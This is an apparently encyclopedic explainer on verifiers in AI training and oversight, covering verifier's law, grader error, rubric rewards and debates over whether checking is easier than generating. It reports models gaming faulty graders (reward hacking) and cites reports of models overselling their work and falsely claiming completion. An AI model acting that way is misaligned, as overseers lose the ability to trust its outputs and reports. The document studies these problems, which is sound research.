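# Does the lack of reliable verifiers slow AI capabilities and human oversight equally?

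## What makes a task hard to verify

In AI research, a verifier is anything that grades an output: a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a person, or another AI model acting as judge. During training, developers use a verifier's scores to steer a model towards better work. Afterwards, an overseer, meaning the person or system that decides whether to accept the model's work or trust the model, also needs a way to check that work. Code that has to pass a good set of tests is easy to verify, but many tasks, such as judging whether a research direction is sound, are hard to verify because there is no cheap, quick and reliable way to grade them. Researchers disagree about whether the shortage of verifiers limits AI capabilities and human oversight equally, or whether models can improve at hard-to-verify work faster than anyone can check it.

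### How training uses a verifier

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its attempts at problems. The model writes several attempts at each problem, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The verifier scores each attempt, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make what it did in high-scoring attempts more likely and what it did in low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many thousands of problems. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer or a test suite, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

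Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average is 0.25. A common training method subtracts this average from each score, so a pass counts for +0.75 and a fail for −0.25. These differences determine how strongly training makes each attempt more or less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A useful verifier therefore has to be accurate and also separate better from worse among the attempts the model actually makes. Training directly optimizes only the score, which researchers call a proxy reward because whether the work improves depends on how well the score represents quality.

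### Verifier's law

Some answers take far less work to check than to find. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei uses this difference to predict which tasks AI will master. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, yet any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Sometimes checking takes more work. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

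Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
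4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

His best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses solutions, scores them and keeps improving on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can test in moments whether a proposed packing fits, test many packings at once, and rank them exactly by the size of the outer hexagon. The solution doesn't have to work for any other problem, so overfitting, normally a fault in machine learning, does no harm.

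The wider evidence for the law is weaker than it looks. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify, that AI has so far solved most of them, and that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, researchers have mostly measured progress on tasks that are easy to score, and the solved benchmarks are weak evidence about other tasks. The law also predicts that hard-to-verify tasks will be harder to train on, but it doesn't specify how much harder or give a threshold of verifiability below which training fails.

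People can also make a task more verifiable by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and a thorough set of test cases spares a reviewer from tracing code line by line. The solver can sometimes supply the means of checking. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains, but the computation can also produce a certificate that a much weaker machine can check quickly. Showing that a problem has no solution is usually harder, because a failed search may just have been too short. For some problems, though, a certificate can also prove that no solution exists.

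How verifiable a task seems also depends on how good the attempts are. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 blog experiment, asked twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a small published study. In that study, two game-playing programs argue over which digit an image shows, while a judge sees only six of its pixels. The experimenter graded three attempts per model against 14 requirements. When attempts were scored as pass or fail, almost all of them failed until GPT-5, when the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When scored by the number of requirements met, the models had improved steadily since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so far off that no check could have told a better one from a worse one, and a model learns nothing from training when every attempt fails in this way. This is only one task, though, and the experimenter could write the 14 requirements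 because the correct result was already published, whereas nobody has such a list for an untested research idea.

### Four sources of difficulty

A task can be hard to verify for several reasons, which call for different remedies. One is that checking takes a lot of work. An essay can be fact-checked, for example, but doing so takes hours. Tools reduce that work. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) counts a task as easy to verify when checking it takes less work than solving it, and most of its examples have a tool that helps with the checking: automatic tests for code, a calculator for arithmetic, and for proofs a program such as Lean, which checks every logical step.

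Delay also makes a task hard to verify. There is a true answer to whether a diet works, a forecast is right, or a business strategy succeeds, but it takes months or years to arrive. A training method that needs thousands of scores an hour can make little use of it.

Some tasks have no agreed standard to check against. Two good editors may want different endings for the same story, and no fact will settle the disagreement. The best available check may be a tally of opinions, which is at least quick to collect.

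The remaining case is the most awkward because a right answer exists and people think they can recognise it, but they are wrong in a consistent direction. Wei's "low noise" property does not separate random grading errors from systematic ones. A grader who misjudges one essay in ten at random will still give better writers higher marks over thousands of essays, because random errors average out. A grader who mistakes length for depth makes a systematic error, which grading more essays does not remove.

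*LLM verification* (2025) makes a related distinction between properties for which human judgment is itself the standard and properties that depend on facts about the world. The first kind takes little effort to check, while the second takes a lot. A single document can have both. Readers of a report on a new drug can tell from the text whether it is clear and well organised, but not whether the drug works.

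### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Much of the research literature sorts tasks into "crisp" and "fuzzy", terms taken from a November 2024 post by the alignment researcher Jan Leike on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The most careful definitions are in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), which argues that AI-run safety research could mislead the people relying on it. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer, as when proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

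Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is a fuzzy task, because nobody can write down the rule that separates pictures with buses from those without. But it is easy to supervise. People who look at the picture answer at once, nearly all of them agree, and they are nearly always right, so their answers make a dependable training signal. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same class. They explain that models write well because people can tell good prose from bad reliably enough to train on.

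A hard-to-supervise fuzzy task is one on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The paper's recurring example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled. Polling more physicists would not have helped, since they shared the belief. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 ended it. Physicists could correct their mistake because hypotheses in physics are fairly easy to test. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have a poorer record of correcting theirs.

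*Benchmarking Real Work* defines "fuzzy" differently, calling a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because nobody can easily tell whether a clear goal was met. By that definition, the bus example is barely fuzzy. The Institute's definition is more useful for questions about training and oversight because it separates tasks without written criteria from tasks where people's judgments are misleading.

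### Is checking easier than doing?

Many plans for supervising AI rely on the hunch that checking work is generally easier than producing it. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave the example that choosing the smartphone you prefer is much easier than building one. John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, disputed the hunch in a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He traces it to computer science, particularly to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are far harder to solve than to check. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so Wentworth argues that this belief supports a much narrower claim, that checking is easier than solving among those problems.

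His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they finish running. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints a word will do. Checking whether a program halts is harder. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide this for every program, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* recounts.

Several commenters replied that the example compares two different jobs, producing one easy case and judging every possible case. One of them gave the example of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall, which is easy because you can make it twelve inches. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches requires very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means. But a customer who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one, just as they could send back a baffling program. Another commenter proposed asking for a proof along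 with the program and rejecting any proof that is too hard to follow. A more technical reply defended the computer science claim that, for a fixed yes-or-no problem with a free choice of proof method, checking can never be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the submitted proof and run the solver's own method.

Wentworth answered that sending work back helps less when someone is trying to fool you, because an adversary looks for cases that seem fine but are not. He also argued that the everyday examples make checking look easier than it is. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem; if missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Catching fraud is easier than committing it only if nobody expects investigators to catch most of it. Writing secure software is easier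 than verifying that a given program is secure.

The commenter with the sand pile accepted that attackers can hide a flaw in one place while defenders must search everywhere. But he argued that confirming a flaw is usually easy once somebody points to it, and that AI systems could do the finding. He had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. He added that delegation needs only a fair chance of catching a cheat. Another participant objected that an assistant that points out one real problem after another never establishes that no problems remain, which is what you want to know.

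Wentworth also doubted the reassuring record, because people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are hard to recognise, however common they were. That argument has force, but on its own it would make the question untestable. The commenter responded by pointing to cases where the truth eventually comes out. If Alice claims that a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in. One such case, from mathematics, supports Wentworth. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the error, and Kempe was not trying to deceive anybody.

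In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth explained how his view differs from that of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about delegating work to AI. Wentworth thinks that most goods in his house are worse than they could be in ways he would never notice. Even a proof that a refrigerator was the right one to buy would not help him, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his long-term values were correct. He also imagines a product that a hundred workers build and that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. After a failure, a worker may have no idea whether his own part was to blame. Commenters answered that buyers only need goods that improve their lives, and that software that passes its tests without doing anything strange already deserves some trust. One of them argued that the danger is output that a reviewer confidently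 misreads, since a confused reviewer can at least ask for an explanation.

The refrigerator example shows that checking can be hard, but not that it is harder than building a refrigerator. On that comparison, Leike and the commenters have the stronger argument for most ordinary work. Wentworth is right that their argument weakens or fails when the checker must establish that the work has no flaws, or when whoever produced it has been selecting for flaws the checker will miss. Wei's website also becomes hard to check under these conditions. Any layperson can see that it loads and shows photographs, but almost none could certify that it is secure.

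### Two gaps with similar names

The *verification gap* is the difference between what models can produce in a domain and what anyone can reliably check there. It widens, for example, when models start writing security-critical code too quickly or intricately for reviewers to follow.

The *generation-verification gap* is a different notion that concerns how well a model can rank its own work. If a model writes twenty proofs and picks the one it rates highest, the gap is how much better that proof is than its average proof. Developers want a large gap because a model that can identify its better attempts can supply scores for its own training. A large gap helps overseers much less, because a model could pick its best proof every time without anyone being able to tell whether that proof is correct.

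## The argument for equal slowing and its four premises

Training and oversight both depend on checking work, so it is natural to expect a shortage of verifiers to hold both back by the same amount. If it did, models could never get far ahead of their overseers on hard-to-verify work, because whatever prevented the checking would also prevent the learning. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. A model improves in a domain only as far as something can grade its outputs there.
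2. Training and oversight need grades of the same standard.
3. The ability to check work grows in step with the ability to produce it.
4. The work that oversight depends on is no harder to check than the work that advances capabilities.

This argument is a reconstruction, as various researchers hold views close to one or two of its premises but don't combine them in this way. Each premise rules out a way for capabilities to advance faster than oversight. For example, if training could use worse grades than oversight needs, models could improve even when the grades were too poor for an overseer to rely on. If checking did not keep pace with production, oversight could fall behind as models improve, even if the two are balanced today.

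### What would count against each premise

The claim that models improve only where something can grade them is easy to make unfalsifiable, because after any improvement one can find something that might have served as a grade. A fair test needs a domain in which developers gave no grades during training, and a measure of ability that training never used, such as how the work turned out a year later. The measure also has to detect partial progress. For example, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that AI judges and simulated research will never teach research taste, because only time shows whether an idea was good. People who make this argument often point out that each new model's ideas are still unusable, but that would also be true if the ideas were getting steadily closer to usable.

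Wei comes closest to this premise. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to build a training environment, and he expects AI to be much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. But his law allows for slower progress on the other tasks.

To test whether training and oversight need the same standard, researchers could measure whether a model trained on a grader's grades really improves, and how often the same grader accepts a bad output. The premise would be false if a grader trained models well but was unfit to approve important work. Writers seldom state this premise outright, but they tend to assume it when they use "verifiable" for both jobs.

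To find out whether checking keeps pace with capabilities, researchers would have to follow the same tasks over several generations of models, recording how good the outputs were and what share of the errors reviewers caught with the best tools of the day. Checking could fall further behind every year even if it remained easier than doing the work, as Leike has claimed it is for academic research, including alignment research. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, cites a case in which a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The same verifier graded both models, so the result shows that checkers have to improve but doesn't show that they can't.

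Testing the last premise would require comparing similar pieces of capabilities and oversight research to see how often experts agree about each and how often later evidence overturns them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith comes close to accepting the premise for experimental alignment research, which he thinks is about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology. In the LessWrong discussion of that piece, he said comparable difficulty is the baseline expectation unless one has a specific reason to think alignment is harder. He believes there is such a reason for the more philosophical part of the field, so he does not fully accept the premise.

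### Narayanan's speed limit

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, holds a view that resembles the first premise but concerns feedback from the real world. He debated it with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025). An agent that books travel meets most of the odd cases only when it books real trips. Narayanan thinks it can learn to handle them, but that it will often have to learn inside real organisations doing real tasks. Developers must wait for that experience to accumulate, and customers don't want the system to make its mistakes on them. Narayanan notes in a set of slides that self-driving cars took decades.

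Tom Reed goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), arguing that an isolated AI that improved itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence, because its gains on evaluations would not carry over outside the lab.

Cotra answered that skills may transfer. Ten million attempts at video games might let a model learn a lawyer's job from 10,000 real examples instead of ten million. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a similar hope among optimists that an AI will first automate software research, then learn new fields mostly from synthetic data, with a little real-world experience to confirm that the method works. Narayanan accepted that three results would count against him: strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, truly convincing simulations, or a lab developing a real-world skill almost entirely in-house,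 such as drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. These are good tests because either side could recognise the results.

Some of the evidence has since changed. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues discussed a Google demonstration in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. A team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They objected that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. But they accepted that the demonstration added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks with little or no help. Software is easy to test, though, so even a flawless demonstration would not have shown the kind of transfer that Narayanan and Cotra were discussing.

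If Narayanan is right, his speed limit helps overseers, because models learn in places where people can watch them fail. But it does not guarantee that capabilities and oversight slow equally. Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own AI research and deploy little of it elsewhere, so outsiders would see few early failures. Even where AI is deployed, customers can report only the mistakes they notice.

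### Real ability, apparent quality and safe use

A lack of verifiers could slow three things. Real ability is how good a model's work is by the intended standard, whether or not anyone can measure it. Apparent quality is how good the work seems to the person or system grading it. Safe use is the range of jobs that people can hand over to the model with justified confidence.

Real ability and apparent quality are hard to separate in ordinary use, but an experiment can do it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with deliberately faulty graders. Because a computer can work out every correct answer, the researchers could plot the model's true accuracy alongside the score the grader gave it. Outside such experiments, the evidence that apparent quality exceeds real ability is mostly anecdotal. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned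 to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

Safe use also depends on how much harm a mistake does. Narayanan observed in 2025 that tools that write research reports were more useful than agents that shop, because a shopping agent's mistakes are expensive. He treats reliability as something to measure separately from capability. A model could therefore become much more capable without becoming safe to use for more jobs, and a better check could make it safer to use at the same level of capability.

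Equal slowing is the claim that a lack of reliable verifiers slows progress in real ability and in safe use equally. Apparent quality also matters because it is the only one of the three a training algorithm responds to directly, and often the only one an overseer sees.

### Random errors average out

Suppose a judge compares two answers and picks the better one 60% of the time. If someone has to approve a single important answer on the judge's word, a 40% chance of error is far too high. But suppose that 101 such judges compare the same two answers, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

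P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), summed from k = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.98.

This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785.

Training usually collects one opinion on each of many pairs of answers, rather than 101 opinions on one pair, and the averaging happens in the model's weights. Suppose working carefully makes answers better, and the judge makes 10,000 comparisons, each between a careful answer and a careless one. On average it favours the careful answer 6,000 times and the careless one 4,000 times, a margin of 2,000. Chance typically shifts that margin by only about 100, so the model still learns to work carefully.

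Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out a general version of this for graders that mark answers right or wrong. They use Youden's index, J, which is the share of good answers the grader accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. A perfect grader has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. If p is the share of the model's attempts that are bad, their simplest model of training gives

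dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the grades vary. Everything on the right apart from J is positive while the model produces both good and bad answers, so the sign of J alone determines the direction. Above zero, bad answers die out, and a noisier grader only makes that take longer. Below zero, they take over. When the researchers added random errors to the grading of Python programs, training switched from helping to harming near J = 0, as predicted.

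Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the grades on 40% of a set of mathematics questions were reversed, which gives J = 0.2 and matches the 60% judge. The model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with correct grades. This result probably overstates how much a model can learn from such a grader. On the same benchmark, a related Qwen model gained 21 points from completely random grades, so some of the skill probably predated the training. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% of grades were reversed, although in theory it should have learned more slowly. Developers also have limited budgets, and slower learning produces a worse model over a fixed amount of training. Random error hinders training, but much less than it hinders someone who must approve a single answer.

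An overseer could try to collect 101 opinions too, but it is difficult to find judges whose mistakes are unrelated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models tended to get the same items wrong, with an average correlation of r = 0.391 between their errors. By a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and 101 would be equivalent to only 2.5. Even three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach just 65% by majority vote. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items that had divided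 them, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

### Systematic errors build up

Now suppose that each of the 101 judges favors answers that sound confident, and that their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. Each judge is right 80% of the time when the better answer sounds more confident, but only 40% of the time when the worse one does. If both situations are equally common, each judge is still right 60% of the time overall.

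| Situation | One judge picks the better answer | Majority of 101 picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer sounds more confident | 80% | almost 100% |
| Worse answer sounds more confident | 40% | 2% |
| Both, equally common | 60% | 51% |

Taking more votes has reduced the accuracy from 60% to 51%, because the majority now almost always gives the same answer on a given pair, and on half the pairs that answer is wrong. Wikipedia's *Condorcet's jury theorem* (2005) notes that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the group worse.

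In training, this judge picks the better answer 60% of the time but the more confident one 70% of the time, so it rewards confidence more strongly than quality. A model can usually change its tone more easily than its understanding. Its apparent quality rises, and its real ability may rise too, since the judge still has some preference for better answers, or it may stall if sounding confident is enough to win. An overseer with the same bias would prefer the new model to the old one and see nothing wrong.

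Egashira and colleagues built an extreme version of this. They asked models to add and subtract decimals, and had the grader accept any answer containing a chosen word. With correct grading, training brought one model to about 86% accuracy. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and its accuracy stopped improving at about 64%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell below 1% because the model began writing Python-like code and making up the output. The grader accepted the answers in both cases, but "Certainly" did less damage because answers that opened with it usually still contained proper working.

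The overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In another test, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly every correct answer. This only slowed training. One model switched to Chinese, and the other padded its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Accepting bad answers was more dangerous than rejecting correct ones, because the model could learn to produce more bad answers.

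These errors were artificial, and the models were small. Results with real graders are more mixed. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, AI judges with 81% accuracy or less left a model worse than it started, and only those with 92% or more improved it. If an 81% accurate judge made only random mistakes, it should still train a model well, so its mistakes were probably not random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined naturally incomplete software tests and found a milder effect. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gaps in the tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, while accuracy on separate tests barely changed. Wrong answer keys had an effect between these two. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers with a model's own mistakes, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when a tenth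 of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Even a mild systematic error can matter to an overseer if it affects many findings in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people could combine individually correct pieces of research into an overconfident judgment that a system is safe. More evidence helps only to the extent that each piece could have gone wrong independently of the others.

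### Rare failures

Many safety decisions concern failures that are rare and harmful. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are dangerous, and a check catches 90% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones. It stops 18 dangerous outputs and lets 2 through. It also flags 49 harmless ones, so only about a quarter of its 67 alarms are real.

This check is a good training signal. It accepts 95% of harmless outputs and 10% of dangerous ones, which gives J = 0.85. Training would push hard against dangerous behaviour, and the 49 false alarms would be spread thinly over many kinds of harmless output. Whether 2 dangerous outputs in 1,000 are acceptable is a separate question that depends on how much harm they do. They probably are acceptable if they are rude replies to customers, but not if they delete a hospital's records.

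A second check would help only if it caught dangerous outputs that the first missed. If the two checks' misses were unrelated, together they would let through an average of 0.2 dangerous outputs per 1,000, but they would raise about 96 false alarms if either check alone could raise one. If both checks missed the same outputs, they would still let through 2.

Training against the check can also make it less useful to an overseer. If training eliminates the 18 dangerous outputs the check can recognise and leaves the 2 it cannot, the model is safer because it produces a tenth as many dangerous outputs. But the check's detection rate has fallen from 90% to zero, and an overseer who still relied on the old figure would take the lack of genuine alarms as proof that the danger had gone.

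The difference between training and approval is whether later corrections can make up for a mistake. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, and k the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect. He argues that over T decisions, the total loss compared with a well-behaved system should grow roughly as ρk√T. If ρ and k are both 1, the total loss is about 10 over 100 decisions and 100 over 10,000, so the average loss per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. This result is not reassuring if a single decision can lose everything, because ρ is then enormous and there may be no later decisions over which to recover.

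Christiano's result also requires grades that are right on average, because low stakes protect against occasional mistakes but not against repeated ones in the same direction. He warns that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong through many small steps, none of which people understood. He has no proof of the result for neural networks.

Overseers can sometimes keep the stakes low by limiting what a model may do, keeping backups and reviewing a sample of its work. They may then need grades no better than those used in training. So the premise that training and oversight need the same standard holds for much routine work, but not for approvals that nobody can undo.

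### Systematic error slows capabilities too

The best defence of equal slowing starts from the fact that systematic errors damage training. In hard-to-verify domains, the serious mistakes are likely to be systematic, so a model's ability to learn despite random noise helps little. A judge who mistakes confidence for insight misleads the overseer and also fails to teach the model insight. Carlsmith makes this point about capabilities research, where developers might ask an AI for a plan to build more advanced AI, receive one that flatters their own mistaken ideas, and watch it fail. He expects such problems to slow capabilities work too, and he expects developers to put a lot of effort into solving them because they need products that work.

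This reply makes equal slowing more plausible for real ability than it seemed from the case of the 60% judge. But apparent quality can still improve faster than real ability, and an overseer who knew that models were making little real progress would still have to work out which impressive outputs to reject. Commercial pressure against failures is also strongest when somebody eventually notices them. Carlsmith himself acknowledges that mistakes may matter less in other fields than in alignment research, and that solutions may arrive too late for alignment research to use.

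Training can also recover when only some steps use a reliable grader. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with a perfect one on some training steps. When the faulty grader had caused a model to stop improving, using the perfect one on one step in ten was mostly enough to get it learning again. In the "python" case, where accuracy had collapsed, they needed it on every second step. Most of the models kept the habit that fooled the faulty grader and learned to combine it with correct answers. A developer with a slow, expensive but trustworthy check could therefore make progress while using it sparingly. An overseer who used it on one high-stakes decision in ten would still rely on the faulty grader for the other nine.

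## Training models without an answer key

Nobody has a perfect grader for short stories or research plans, not even one that could be used on only every tenth training step. Developers have still trained models on these tasks, using graders that are inexpensive to run and always available but often wrong. If models improve only where something can grade their work reliably, progress on these tasks should stall.

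The crudest such grader is the model's own most common answer. The model attempts a mathematics problem several times, and whichever answer comes up most often counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which only 37% of these stand-in answers were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If all eight attempts are wrong and only two share the most common answer, the other six still correctly receive no reward. This method raised one model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from 12.9 to 40.2, although the model may have seen the problems before. Longer training on larger sets of problems went badly. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the training score kept rising. In another study, obtaining correct answers for a fifth of the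 problems prevented such a collapse, but only when the researchers targeted particular problems.

Grading by the most common answer works only when separate attempts can produce the same answer. Two good stories are almost never identical, so training on open-ended work needs another source of grades.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

The usual source is a rubric, a written list of criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational testing. Some rubrics ask for a mark on each of several qualities, such as clarity. Others reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply mentions a drug's side effects. Training then runs as it does with automatic tests, except that the rewards come from the rubric in three steps:

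1. A person or a model writes the criteria and gives each a weight.
2. A judge, usually another language model, scores each of the model's answers on each criterion.
3. A program combines the scores into one reward per answer.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains AI agents to write research reports, uses a weighted average in the last step. The judge gives each criterion a whole number from 0 to 4, which the program divides by 4 to get a score s between 0 and 1. If w is a criterion's weight, the rubric's part of the reward is

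R = Σ(w × s) / Σw.

A report that scores 4 on a criterion of weight 3 and 2 on a criterion of weight 1 earns (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

According to *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the 2025 paper *Rubrics as Rewards* found that training on rubrics beat training on overall ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of conversations about health, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The results also depend on what the rubric's writer knew, because a rubric can include part of an answer key even when the task seems to have none. Gupta and Joshi cite a HealthBench comparison in which a model trained on rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9, against 32.0 for a model trained on rubrics written without one.

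Judging every answer also takes a lot of computation. *PaperGym* (2026), a project on writing research plans, lists this as one of the method's two bottlenecks, along with models learning to exploit the judge's blind spots.

### Comparing attempts instead of scoring them

A judge that scores answers one at a time has to place each on a fixed scale. If it gives nearly every answer nine out of ten, the scores barely differ, and the model being trained has little to learn from.

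Pairwise judging doesn't use a scale. The judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and an answer's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. If a model writes four stories and one of them beats two of the other three, that story's reward is 2/3. The judge has to rank the stories correctly but doesn't need a consistent idea of what a score of seven means. Because every comparison has one winner, the average reward in a group is always 1/2, whether the stories are terrible or excellent. The average therefore can't drift upwards, but the developer needs a separate test to find out whether the model is improving.

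Comparing answers on one criterion at a time also helps. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that, when answers are close in quality, an overall verdict that weighs K criteria equally carries about 1/K² as much information about any one criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. For 13 criteria, that is about 1/169.

The drawback of pairwise comparison is the number of comparisons it requires. Four stories make 6 pairs and eight make 28, and each pair needs a separate comparison for each criterion. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that pairwise training took roughly six times as long as training with individual scores and did not make up for a weak judge.

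### Measuring the generation-verification gap

Motwani and colleagues gave the generation-verification gap an exact definition so that they could test it. Let G be the expected quality of one attempt, and V(N) the expected quality of the attempt that the model itself picks as the best of N. Then

generation-verification gap = V(N) − G.

If a model's stories average 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ones it picks from groups of eight average 0.56, its gap for N = 8 is 0.06.

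The researchers tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair and chose the story that won most often. A much stronger model, GPT-5.2, then judged the chosen story against other stories for the same prompt. The chosen stories won more than half the time even when N was 2, and they won more often as N grew. The larger model gained more from choosing than the smaller one at every N. Because GPT-5.2 was the judge, the results show that small models can pick out stories a stronger model prefers, but people may prefer different ones.

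When N is 2, the gap is the average difference in quality between two attempts, multiplied by how far the judge's average chance of picking the better one exceeds one half. The average chance gives more weight to pairs that differ more in quality. Suppose pairs of stories differ in quality by 0.2 on average, and the judge picks the better one 60% of the time however large the difference. The gap is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. With a perfect judge it would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the 60% judge captures a fifth of the possible gain.

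Motwani and colleagues also proved that, for a very small and idealised training step, the improvement in average quality is proportional to this gap. Under those conditions, the 60% judge would make learning five times slower but not stop it. They don't claim that the proof guarantees this in real training, where steps are larger and the gap changes as the model changes. The gap can fall to zero if the attempts become equally good or equally bad, or if the judge can no longer tell them apart. It can also turn negative if the model starts writing in a way that the judge prefers but that is worse, and further training then does harm.

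### A rubric that grows during training

Rubric Curriculum RL is meant to maintain the gap by changing what the judge looks for. The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training. At first it compares stories only on whether they do what the prompt asked. Every 100 steps, the method adds a new criterion, starting with plot, character and tension and ending with originality, the thirteenth. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

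When the researchers trained models on one criterion at a time, the stories kept getting better on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The researchers therefore chose to add a criterion after 100 steps, which changes the target before the stories get too much worse in other ways.

Suppose that three criteria are active and the model has written four stories. One story wins one of its three comparisons on the newest criterion, two of three on an older one, and all three on the other. Its reward is

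1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 ≈ 0.58.

The group average is 0.5, so training makes this story slightly more likely, even though it lost most of its comparisons on the newest criterion. In the experiments, the model usually wrote eight stories per prompt.

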